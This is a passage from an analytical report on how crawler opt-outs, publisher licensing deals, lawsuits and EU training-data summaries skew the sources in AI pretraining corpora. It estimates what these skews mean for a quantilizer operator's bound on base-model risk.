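### Which sites refuse

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, studied a much larger set, the million websites that Chrome users visit most. They downloaded the sites' robots.txt files in September 2025 and used Common Crawl's stored copies to track changes since January 2023.

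Of these million sites, 10.6% disallow GPTBot, 9.5% disallow Common Crawl's crawler, 9.1% disallow ClaudeBot and 8.9% disallow Google-Extended. Some of these sites disallow all crawlers, but only 4.0% of the million disallow Google's ordinary search crawler, so at least 6.6% allow Google Search and disallow GPTBot.

Popular sites are more likely to refuse GPTBot. Among the top 100,000 sites, 13.4% refuse it, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. The rate also varies by subject. More than 14% of news and entertainment sites refuse it, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shops.

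The differences are widest among news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 3,668 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating organization, had scored for accuracy and political leaning.

| News outlets | Share that refuse GPTBot |
| --- | --- |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
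| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

If every outlet published the same amount, a crawl that honoured opt-outs would keep 44.6% of the text from the most accurate outlets and 96.3% of the text from the least accurate. The ratio of text from the least accurate outlets to text from the most accurate would rise by a factor of about 2.2. A reader could not infer this shift from the corpus-wide refusal rate of a few per cent.

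The political pattern also appears outside the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used an older dataset that scores 15,200 domains by how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared links to them on Twitter. Of the domains with a politically mixed audience, 18.5% refuse GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly left-leaning and 7.0% of strongly right-leaning ones. The difference is recent, since in September 2022, before GPTBot existed, 2.6% of mixed domains and 3.0% of partisan ones refused Common Crawl.

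*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found a similar split between 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 sites that regularly publish false or misleading claims. The study checked the sites' rules for 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and misinformation sites named fewer than one. The blocking rate among reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the rate among misinformation sites stayed below 10%.

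Both studies rely on Media Bias/Fact Check and would share any bias in its ratings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent ratings. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also suggest that popularity may explain part of the gap, since popular sites have more money and staff to manage crawlers. The reason for the gap hardly matters for predicting what a crawler that obeys opt-outs will collect. It matters more for predicting whether the gap will last, since small sites could catch up if refusing crawlers became easier.

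In terms of the covariance formula, an operator should worry that less reliable text gains weight, which would make the base more dangerous than the reference if unreliable articles also tend to recommend more harmful actions. Neither study tested whether they do. The link is easy to believe for medical advice but much less clear for party politics, where an article can be badly slanted without suggesting that the reader do anything.

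### Changes in a corpus made from Common Crawl

Refusals affect a model only if they change what developers train on. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for such a change in FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus that the AI platform Hugging Face makes from Common Crawl. They found that the share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% in a 2020 release to 0.26% in a 2025 release. The share from hyperpartisan outlets rose from 19.3% to 24.8% for right-wing outlets and from 18.9% to 22.4% for left-wing ones.

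The partisan shares are hard to interpret because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't specify what they are shares of. If they referred to the whole corpus, more than a third of FineWeb in 2020 would have come from hyperpartisan outlets and less than half a per cent from highly factual ones. They may instead be shares of the text from rated outlets only. On the separate scale based on Twitter audiences, the hyperpartisan share rose more modestly, from 27.7% to 31.0%. The paper's discussion section gives much larger increases, of 54.6% for left-wing and 43.5% for right-wing domains, but these don't match the results section, whose figures are safer to use.

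Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not conclude that refusals caused the change, and a rough calculation supports their caution. Suppose a crawl lost 7% of hyperpartisan text and 18.5% of everything else, in line with the rates at which domains on the Twitter scale refuse GPTBot. The hyperpartisan share would rise from 27.7% to about 30%, close to what they observed. But if the other text came mostly from ordinary websites, about 9.5% of which refuse Common Crawl, the share would reach only about 28%. So refusals could explain most of the rise or very little of it. Partisan sites may also have published more, and the comparison starts three years before GPTBot.

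A change in the mix of sources would also affect a model's wording. In the 2025 release, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared five million sentences from each partisan side with five million from politically mixed domains. "Immigrant" appeared unusually often with "detention" in the left-leaning text and with "illegal" in the right-leaning text.

They found no decline in "educational quality", which a language model scores from 0 to 5 for each passage. The share of FineWeb that scored at least 3 rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. This is some evidence against the fear that opt-outs would leave mostly junk. It isn't strong evidence about safety, because a passage can resemble a good lesson and still be wrong. The later period also includes more than a year of crawling from before GPTBot.

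### Refusing every crawler by default

Most of these measurements come from a period when a site owner who wanted to refuse AI crawlers but still admit search engines had to name each AI crawler. Some large publishers have since switched to robots.txt files that list the crawlers they accept and disallow everything in the asterisk group, which covers all unnamed crawlers.

*More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that Reuters and Time had adopted such lists. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, did the same in May. The Journal accepts more than 60 bots, including search engine crawlers and three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the Journal's parent company.

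Few publishers so far disallow all bots by default. Deck cites an analysis of 1,000 leading English-language publishers by Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, in which about 2% did so, many of them owned by News Corp. But the practice makes robots.txt files easier to interpret, because any crawler the file doesn't name has no permission. In an ordinary file, a missing crawler may be one the owner accepts or one the owner has never heard of. Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, so most owners have never heard of most of them.

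A server can also refuse to send pages to a crawler, which robots.txt doesn't show. Deck reports that the publisher People Inc. began to block bots this way by default at the start of 2026, and went from blocking 2,000 bots to more than 30,000. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this kind of blocking by requesting pages under the names of AI crawlers. 16.9% of reputable news sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites turned away both ClaudeBot and "anthropic-ai". Among the sites that did so, nearly half of the reputable ones also refused the crawlers in robots.txt, compared with less than 2% of the misinformation ones.

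Misinformation sites are less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest. Fewer than 5% of them refuse any particular AI crawler in robots.txt, but about twice as many actually block these two crawlers. Estimating selection weights from robots.txt alone would therefore give those sites too much weight. However, the blocking that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found depended only on the name the crawler gave, so a crawler using another name could still get in.

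A hosting or security company can also decide for a site's owner whether to block crawlers. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a change that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, scheduled for 15 September 2026. On newly added domains, Cloudflare would block training crawlers from pages with advertising unless the owner chose otherwise. In the sample of Longpre and colleagues, 53.2% of the largest domains carried advertising, compared with 5.4% of the random ones. If Cloudflare extended the rule to existing sites, it would again mainly affect large ones. The resulting gaps in training data would partly reflect Cloudflare's default setting rather than decisions by thousands of site owners.

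### One refusal for all training

The single training opt-out that Kelley proposed would remove the accidental differences only between developers that support it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that Anthropic has begun adding support and that Google plans to do so in 2027. Cooper writes that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have all committed to deploying it by 2027. Meta has made no such commitment.

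The change will probably make measurements of opt-outs worse before it makes them better. The number of sites refusing training under the new name started at zero. If only 3% of sites refuse under that name in mid-2027, an observer won't know whether the other 97% accept training or haven't updated their files.

Microsoft's transition could change the selection even if no site owner changes their mind. Microsoft has treated two older page settings, NoArchive and NoCache, as refusals of AI use. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that sites relying on these settings will lose this protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch; Abu-Fadel gives the date as 1 February. Pages whose owners thought they had refused could then enter Microsoft's training data.

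Owners can also exempt parts of a site from an opt-out. Sasson reproduces an example from the draft in which a site refuses training on everything except its press kit. If many companies did this, models would learn about them mostly from their own publicity. Researchers who classified whole domains as open or closed, as Longpre and colleagues did, would miss the effect.

Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, told the trade press that the companies should have waited for the Internet Engineering Task Force to finish its review, and objected that silence counts as permission under the draft. Cooper points out that the proposal has no matching preference for search, although the proposal's supporters include Google and Microsoft, which together run almost the whole search market. A site therefore can't use it to accept search and refuse training in one clear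 statement. Cooper adds that the industry's attention has moved from training to what models do with pages when they answer a question, which the signal doesn't cover.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, raises the most important objection for the question of hidden selection. Abu-Fadel reports his complaint that the four companies have not promised to stop using Common Crawl or buying text from other companies' scrapers.

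### Whether crawlers obey

All the rates so far describe what site owners asked for. The data a developer collected also depends on whether its crawlers complied.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two tests of whether crawlers obey robots.txt files: Liu and colleagues, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), and Kim and colleagues, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). In their summary, the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues agree about Liu's results but describe Kim's as showing only moderate compliance, with some violations by crawlers using false names. The evidence is fairly good for the big companies' declared crawlers, but it doesn't cover crawlers they might run under other names.

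There has been at least one such accusation. According to Chowdhury, Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared names and changing network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler. Cloudflare benefits from such findings because it sells protection against crawlers, but this way of evading refusals would work for anyone willing to use it.

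False names also weaken the test that site owners can run on their own server logs. A visitor calling itself GPTBot that fetches a forbidden page might be someone else's scraper, and if the log shows no visit from GPTBot, OpenAI could in principle have visited under another name. Chowdhury describes a partial remedy called Web Bot Auth, which an Internet Engineering Task Force working group adopted for standardization on 1 September 2026. A crawler signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key published by the crawler's operator. A valid signature on a forbidden request would be good evidence against the operator, but a missing signature proves nothing because nobody can force a crawler to sign.

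According to Abu-Fadel, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt files. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or up to about 1,000 a day for each property. A crawler can read the rules once and then fetch many pages, so the low percentage is compatible with full compliance.

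A company can also obey a site's refusal of its training crawler and still collect the site's text for other uses. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training data and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages when a user asks about them. Only 6.5% of the top million sites refuse ChatGPT-User. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that if a company trains on its users' conversations without further filtering, text from a page that refused GPTBot could enter the training data through a chat.

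Cooper mentions another reason to expect compliance. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including most of the largest American and European developers, commit to respecting machine-readable preferences. This commitment makes a violation more damaging to the company, but only if an outsider discovers it.

### Text that refusals don't reach

All the text that Longpre and colleagues call restricted was already in a public corpus. Common Crawl collected the pages in C4 in April 2019, more than four years before websites could refuse GPTBot by name. The restriction figures therefore give the share of old training text that a crawler could no longer fetch if it obeyed opt-outs, and a developer who uses the old copy loses none of that text. Similarly, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, the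 more educational part of FineWeb, came from domains that now forbid Common Crawl to fetch those pages.

The L values in the first table are thus too high for a developer who combines old corpora with new crawls, at least on subjects where the old pages are still useful. They can be far too low for recent subjects. Suppose a tax rule changed in 2025 and most of the good explanations appeared on publishers' sites that had refused crawlers by then. Older copies can't replace those explanations, so a prompt about the new rule could have a very large L. A description of the selection must include the crawl dates as well as the list of refusals, but robots.txt files don't show which crawls a developer used.

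Outsiders can check more about Common Crawl itself. In September 2025 Common Crawl (2025) published a registry of every legal request it had received to exclude a publisher's material, and promised to add new ones. It explained that many users of the archive did not know about these requests. Since the archive is also public, anyone can check whether the listed publishers appear in later crawls. The registry does not show which developers deleted those publishers' pages from copies they had already downloaded.

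## What licensing deals reveal and leave out

Unlike robots.txt files, licences are private contracts, so outsiders know about them mostly from press releases, news reports and a few court records. They can find out fairly easily who has made a deal with whom, but it's much harder to find out whether a developer trained a model on the licensed text.

### Permissions that change the base

A licence grants several permissions, most of which don't affect a base model. The table uses terms that FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* lists from publicly announced deals, and adds exclusivity.

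| Permission | What the buyer may do | Effect on the base distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Put the text in the corpus from which a model first learns | Can raise the text's weight |
| Fine-tuning | Train a finished base model further on the text | None on the base model itself |
| Retrieval | Fetch articles when a user asks a question | None on the model, but the articles become part of the prompt |
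| Display | Show summaries, quotations and links | None |
| Archive access | Receive old articles, often including paywalled ones | None unless the buyer trains on them |
| Exclusivity | Stop competitors from getting the same licence | Can lower the text's weight in competitors' models |

When an operator samples from a chatbot with web search, the model continues a prompt that contains licensed articles, so the base depends on current retrieval deals as well as old training data. An operator who runs downloaded weights without search doesn't have this problem.

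The two main kinds of deal, for training and for retrieval, also leave different records. According to Digiday's *WTF is AI 'grounding' licensing*, buyers typically pay for training with a lump sum or a fixed fee over several years, and for retrieval according to use. A publisher with a retrieval deal therefore has some count of how often the buyer used its articles, but one with a training deal may never learn whether the buyer trained on its articles unless it negotiated a right to audit.

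### What the companies announced

OpenAI's deal with Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild, Welt, Politico and Business Insider, explicitly covers training. It allows ChatGPT to summarize the publisher's articles and OpenAI to use them for "advancing the training" of its language models (OpenAI, *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism*, 2023).

The News Corp deal is vaguer. The companies announced in OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) that OpenAI would receive current and archived articles, which it could display in response to questions and use "to enhance its products". The announcement doesn't mention training, and enhancing a product could mean training a model on the archive or building a better search index.

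Journalists have interpreted OpenAI's deal with News Corp differently. Press Gazette, a trade publication that tracks licences and lawsuits, describes it as covering the use of News Corp's content in OpenAI's language models. Newsday contrasts it with OpenAI's earlier deals, which it describes as mostly for training. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the deal was worth more than $250 million over five years, but the price doesn't show what OpenAI bought.

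Google was clearer about its Reddit deal, writing in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* that access to Reddit's Data API, which supplies posts in a structured form, would help it "display, train on, and otherwise use" them. Reddit's own announcement, quoted in Tech.co's *Reddit Data Will Soon Be Used to Train AI Models for Google*, mentions "more efficient ways to train models". Google may already have crawled many of these posts. If so, the licence could have changed how Google got the text more than how much of it was used in training.

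A publisher can also sell different permissions to different buyers. Le Monde let OpenAI train on its articles in 2024 but excluded training from its deal with Perplexity a year later. The New York Times sued OpenAI, then sold Amazon the right to display excerpts and train on its journalism.

News Corp's deal with Meta apparently covers both uses as well. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) quotes the Journal's report that Meta may retrieve new articles and train on archives. The Journal cited people familiar with the matter. TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* reports that spokespeople for the two companies confirmed the deal but wouldn't share its terms.

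### Allow-lists that follow the deals

Some of this selection is visible in robots.txt. News Corp's subsidiary Dow Jones has OpenAI's crawlers on its allow-list. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had already found in 2025 that The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly refused others. They attribute such exceptions to licensing.

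But a publisher that lets a bot onto its site hasn't necessarily licensed its work for training. The Washington Post is on that list, although Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* notes that the Post's announced deal with OpenAI doesn't mention training. Southern reports that Reuters also admits some bots because they send it readers or help keep the site running.

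Blocking a crawler doesn't prove that a publisher's text is missing from the training data, either. FT Strategies compared the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026 with the deals it could find. The Journal and Time allowed all of OpenAI's crawlers, but the Associated Press blocked GPTBot despite its deal with OpenAI. USA Today blocked Meta's crawlers even though it reportedly had a deal with Meta, and El País blocked Perplexity's crawler although its owner had a partnership with that company. The three publishers that blocked crawlers could still be delivering their articles through a private feed.

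Reddit may have sent different robots.txt files to different visitors. Willison (2024) found that the public file began disallowing all crawlers around 25 June 2024, but that a Google testing tool appeared to receive another version. Willison thought this was probably connected to the licensing deal, though nobody had confirmed it. If Reddit did send different files, researchers who download the public one are reading different rules from those Google's crawler follows.

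### Is training fading from the deals?

Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, keeps a spreadsheet of AI licensing deals, which had 99 entries by September 2026. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports his view that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50%. Kelly thinks the money is moving towards retrieval, though he doesn't think training is finished.

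The two figures aren't comparable, because a deal mainly for retrieval that also permits training would count in the 2024 figure but not in the current one. Kelly's yearly counts, in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), are better evidence that retrieval has grown. Deals for live access or attribution rose from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, with 34 projected for 2026. These deals could have grown without any fall in licensing for training.

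Press Gazette's list also suggests a shift, but an earlier one. It dates about 20 deals or groups of deals to 2024, and its descriptions of six mention training or use in language models: Reddit, Reuters, Le Monde with Prisa, the Financial Times, Dotdash Meredith and News Corp. All six are from February to May, and none of the ten later entries for that year mentions training.

Digiday has 16 entries for 2025. The New York Times deal with Amazon clearly covers training. Digiday also reports that Meta's December deals put publishers' content into Meta's Llama model, but Press Gazette reports that they supply real-time content to Meta's assistant. News Corp's 2026 deal with Meta is a clear exception to the trend. Reach, a British newspaper group, may be another, since its chief executive told staff that Reach's content "supports" Amazon's Nova model.

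So announcements now mention training less often, but Kelly's claim about 2024 is hard to reconcile with Press Gazette's list unless many deals permitted training without anyone mentioning it. That is quite possible, since Digiday introduces its own timeline by saying that these agreements typically allow training, although few of the entries mention it. An operator shouldn't take an announcement that doesn't mention training as evidence that the developer left the text out.

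Paul Bannister of Raptive told Digiday that publishers expect many early training deals to lapse. If they do, models already trained on the licensed text would keep what they learned, and the public record doesn't show whether developers could use their stored copies to train the next model.

The number of deals depends on what is counted. Brown's *Platforms and Publishers* listed 100 confirmed deals in February 2025, covering some 704 news brands. *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026), which focuses on professional information, counted more than 90 in June 2026. Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker* covers academic publishers that sell their work as training data. A former dealmaker at Meta told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Kelly had logged 91 public deals in June, so that ratio would mean roughly 4,500 to 9,000 private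 ones. This is only a guess, but even a tenth of that number would make the public lists a poor guide to what developers have bought. Anthropic had no public deals in Kelly's June count, though a data supplier told Kelly that the company had probably bought licences privately.

### A licensed source repeated ten times

Even a published contract would leave out most of what an operator needs to know. Permission to train on a text doesn't show whether the developer used it in pretraining, how many times the developer repeated it, or what the developer removed to make room for it.

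Suppose a licensed newspaper archive makes up 0.1% of a corpus, or one document in every 1,000, and the corpus otherwise matches the reference distribution. If the developer repeats the archive ten times, there are ten archive documents for every 999 others. The archive's share is then 10/1,009, or 0.99%, which is 9.9 times its share of the reference. The table compares this with other things the developer could have done under the same licence.

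| What the developer did | Archive's share of training text | L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left the archive out of pretraining | 0% | 1.001 |
| Used it once | 0.1% | 1 |
| Repeated it ten times | 0.99% | 9.9 |
| Repeated it ten times and filtered out half of everything else | 1.96% | 19.6 |

Suppose one in 100,000 documents in the reference recommends a ruinous investment scheme, and all of these documents are in the archive. An operator with q = 0.1 who trusted the reference would expect the scheme in at most one in 10,000 answers. The tenfold repetition raises that limit to about one in 1,000, assuming the model copies the proportions of its training text.

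The effect varies by subject. If the newspaper supplied 5% of the original text on a subject, repetition raises its share to about 34%, so L is 6.9. Its share rises to 91% if it supplied half, but L is then only 1.8. The model could therefore imitate one newspaper almost exclusively on local politics in that newspaper's city, even though L looked harmless. That might not endanger anyone, but the model's output would be an unrepresentative sample of human opinion.

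The developer may also have a fixed budget of training tokens, in which case the nine extra copies displace 0.9% of the corpus. The loss would hardly matter if it were spread evenly, but if it all came from a collection of forum posts that made up 1.8% of the corpus, half of those posts would disappear. No licence announcement would reveal that, because the forum wasn't a party to the deal.

### What lawsuits have disclosed

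Courts can force companies to disclose records they would not publish voluntarily, and the US government's antitrust case against Google produced one useful figure. Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt out* reports that, according to an internal document from August 2024, Google removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out of AI training. For that collection alone, L would be 2.

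The figure is surprisingly high, since a few months earlier Longpre and colleagues had found that websites barred Google's AI use of only 9.8% of the text on C4's largest domains. Google's collection may have contained more publishers' text, or Google may have counted refusals differently. Google's collection was small next to the trillions of words in modern training corpora, so it would be a mistake to apply L = 2 to its Gemini models as a whole.

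The same hearing showed that one company can have several bases. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified that the opt-out covers DeepMind's training of Gemini, but that other parts of Google can train the model further for their own products. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025) reports that Google's search products can therefore learn from text whose publishers opted out of AI training.

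A lawsuit by book authors produced a different kind of disclosure from Anthropic, which agreed to pay them $1.5 billion to settle it. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling described more than seven million books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and printed books that it had bought and scanned. Anthropic trained on selected subsets of this library. The ruling is good evidence of where the books came from, but a count of downloaded books doesn't give the selection weight of any of them.

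The news cases against OpenAI have revealed less about its sources. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling in November 2026. In a brief filed on 23 October, OpenAI defended pretraining on articles as "transformative", meaning it put them to a new purpose, and reported that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes that the public version is redacted and the full brief is sealed. The 24 outputs show how rarely a finished chatbot copied the articles, but they don't measure how heavily the base model trained on them.

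Lawyers also look for evidence that helps their clients, which may have little to do with the composition of a corpus. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes messages in which the head of ChatGPT called AI products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. The messages help the Times argue that it lost business, but an operator can't calculate anything from them.

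Letting outsiders query the training data through OpenAI would be a more promising disclosure. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the Times and other publishers have asked the judge to penalize OpenAI for allegedly hiding, for two years, tools that could search its training data for their articles. If the tools exist, OpenAI could answer questions about a specific source without publishing the whole corpus.

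Litigation evidence is uneven because it covers only the sources whose owners sued and the facts their claims required. Some of it concerns only retrieval. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun counted 119,467 articles that Perplexity allegedly took to answer questions, and that number has no bearing on a base model. CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) reports that the vast majority of news publishers can afford neither a lawsuit nor a formal deal. Settlements can also end the search for evidence early. Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with the Times before going public, and the sealed parts of the record might then stay sealed.

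### Do licences repair the gaps?

Licensing deals could undo some of the damage from opt-outs. The most accurate news outlets are the most likely to refuse crawlers, but several large newspapers and news agencies have sold access to text that a compliant crawler would miss. A paywalled archive may also contain careful reporting that was never open to crawlers. If accurate reporting tends to recommend less harmful actions, adding it to the training data lowers the base's expected cost.

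The publishers who get deals aren't a random sample of those who refuse crawling. Sag (2025), in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, argues that deals are feasible only with large, concentrated rightsholders and can't supply enough text for leading models. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) finds that local newspapers, indigenous media and non-English publishers are effectively absent from the market. It also cites a European Parliament study that concluded that selective deals produce biased and incomplete datasets.

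The evidence for a bias towards large publishers is stronger than for a bias towards English. OpenAI has deals with Axel Springer, Le Monde, Spain's Prisa and the Nordic publisher Schibsted, and Agence France-Presse supplies the French company Mistral with stories in six languages. But these are all big organizations that serve wealthy markets or publish in widely read languages. Smaller publishers can join collective schemes such as ProRata's, which has signed up more than 500 publications, but ProRata uses their articles to answer questions, which doesn't put them back into any base model's training data.

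ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) predicts that only a few large AI companies will be able to afford high-quality archives. A smaller developer that obeys opt-outs would have to train without that material or rely on old copies.

A developer can restore the total amount of reliable text and still distort its mix of sources. Suppose 55 of 100 equally large, accurate news outlets refuse crawlers, and the developer licenses 11 of those 55 and repeats their text five times. With the 45 open outlets, this restores the original volume of accurate news. But the 11 licensed outlets now have five times their normal weight, and the other 44 have none. L among these outlets is 5, and the licences don't help with a prompt about a town whose only newspaper is one of the 44.

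## What developers disclose about their data and filters

Only the developer knows fully how a model's training data was selected, but European Union law now requires developers to publish part of this information on a standard form. On that form, the largest developers give useful information about opt-outs, little about licences and almost none about curation.

### The form that European law requires

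The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form, which providers of open-weight models must fill in too. The summary is due when the model goes on the EU market, but providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. Since August 2026, a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

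| Part of the data | What the developer must publish | What a quantilizer's operator still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All text | One of three size ranges, types of content, languages | The share of each type |
| Public datasets | The name of each one that exceeds 3% of the public data used, and the general approach to choosing parts of it | The amount taken from each |
| Licensed text | Whether any licences exist | The publishers, the amounts and the repetitions |
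| The developer's own crawl | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The amount from each domain, and the other 90% of domains |
| Synthetic text | The models that generated it | The amount |
| Filters | Measures against illegal content and for respecting opt-outs | Quality filters, cut-offs and retention rates |

The Commission left these gaps deliberately to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". It does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, and the field on filters excludes "data selection practices", such as those meant to make the model more capable. Yet one of its stated aims is to help companies that build products on a model assess the diversity of its training data. A quantilizer's operator is in the same position as those companies, and can't assess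 diversity from a list of content types without amounts.

The size ranges are too wide to help an outsider estimate how much data the filters kept. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the top one has no upper limit. Developers also report the size after filtering, and an outsider would need the size before filtering as well to work out a retention rate.

The list of domains would be the most useful field if developers filled it in. For a crawl of five million domains, it would have 500,000 names. Researchers could check it for the 3,668 news outlets that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, and compare how often accurate and inaccurate outlets of similar size appear. This would test whether opt-outs had shifted the developer's own crawl towards unreliable news. The test would not cover text from Common Crawl, which belongs in the field for public datasets.

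The form also covers all stages of training together, so a developer that used synthetic text only to teach a finished base model to follow instructions gives the same answer as one that used it in pretraining. This matters to an operator who wants to sample from the base model, because synthetic text in pretraining could make L infinite.

### What three closed developers wrote

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

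| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | None named |
| Crawler policy | GPTBot, "designed to respect" robots.txt | ClaudeBot, respects robots.txt "where appropriate" | A link to a list of crawlers, which obey robots.txt; sites can also use Google-Extended |
| Dates of the crawl | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | Only the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025 |
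| Domains crawled | Categories only | Categories, and endings such as .com and .org | Categories only |
| Licensed text | "Other"; no partners named | "Yes"; no partners named | No partners named |
| Filters | Duplicates, quality, safety, personal information, piracy sites | "Filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" of illegal content | Duplicates, quality, safety; may remove pornographic or violent content |
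| Cut-offs and retention rates | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Mixture weights and repetition | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sources of synthetic text | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialized models | Unnamed models, some of them unreleased | The Gemini 3 family and unnamed internal models |

None of the three lists the domains it crawled. OpenAI's categories include patent repositories, legal resources and document-sharing services. Anthropic's include technical documentation and mathematics sites, and Google's are the educational, government, legal and research sectors. None of them mentions news, although it was a major source of text among the largest domains Longpre and colleagues studied. Opt-outs may have removed most of the news, or it may fall under a heading such as OpenAI's "general-interest sites". Developers in copyright disputes with newspapers also have a reason not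 to mention newspapers as a source.

OpenAI names GPTBot as its only crawler but gives a collection period that begins ten years before it introduced GPTBot. Either some of the text came from another source, or the dates refer to something other than GPTBot's visits. ClaudeBot's collection began in March 2024, after many sites had started to refuse AI crawlers. Older versions of web pages would have had to come from Common Crawl or another dataset. Anthropic doesn't specify which years of Common Crawl it used, so outsiders can't tell how far old copies filled the gaps left by recent refusals.

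Developers write even less about licences. OpenAI ticked neither "Yes" nor "No", and explained that its partnerships may include rights to display content "and/or" access to archives. That explanation is as ambiguous as its announcement of the News Corp deal. Anthropic ticked "Yes", which is clearer and supports the data supplier's guess that the company had bought licences privately. The answer does not show whether licensed text makes up a thousandth of the corpus or a tenth.

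### Refusals that reach Common Crawl

OpenAI writes in its summary that, for public web datasets, it takes steps to apply opt-out signals, including robots.txt rules for GPTBot, where they are available. That would partly address the publishers' complaint about Common Crawl.

If the statement is accurate and OpenAI applies today's refusals to old copies as well as new crawls, the earlier estimate of L for C4's largest domains, 1.35, needs no reduction for old copies, and newer refusals would raise it. But OpenAI doesn't specify which version of a site's robots.txt it uses. When Common Crawl collected a page in 2019, the site's robots.txt had no rule for GPTBot, so a developer that checked the 2019 file would keep the page.

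The other two summaries are less specific. Anthropic's answer on opt-outs covers only ClaudeBot's behaviour and omits pages from Common Crawl, although the form also has room for the practices of third parties that supplied datasets. Google lists "honoring robots.txt" among its filtering techniques but doesn't say whether this applies to datasets that other organizations collected.

Site owners could test such statements if developers answered their questions. The Commission recommends that developers tell a rightsholder, on request, whether they scraped and trained on protected content from a particular domain. Compliance is voluntary, and the recommendation covers only domains missing from the published list. Still, if a few hundred publishers pooled the replies, they would know roughly which kinds of outlets a developer used. A quantilizer's operator has no comparable right to ask and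 would depend on the publishers to share the results.

### Filters with a purpose but no setting

All three developers disclose the purpose of some of their filters. Google's summary lists violent content among the things Google may remove, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* adds that Google filters harmful content "on a case-by-case basis". An operator can't tell from this whether the filter removes only instructions for attacks or also removes court reports, so the operator doesn't know the sign of the covariance between selection weight and cost.

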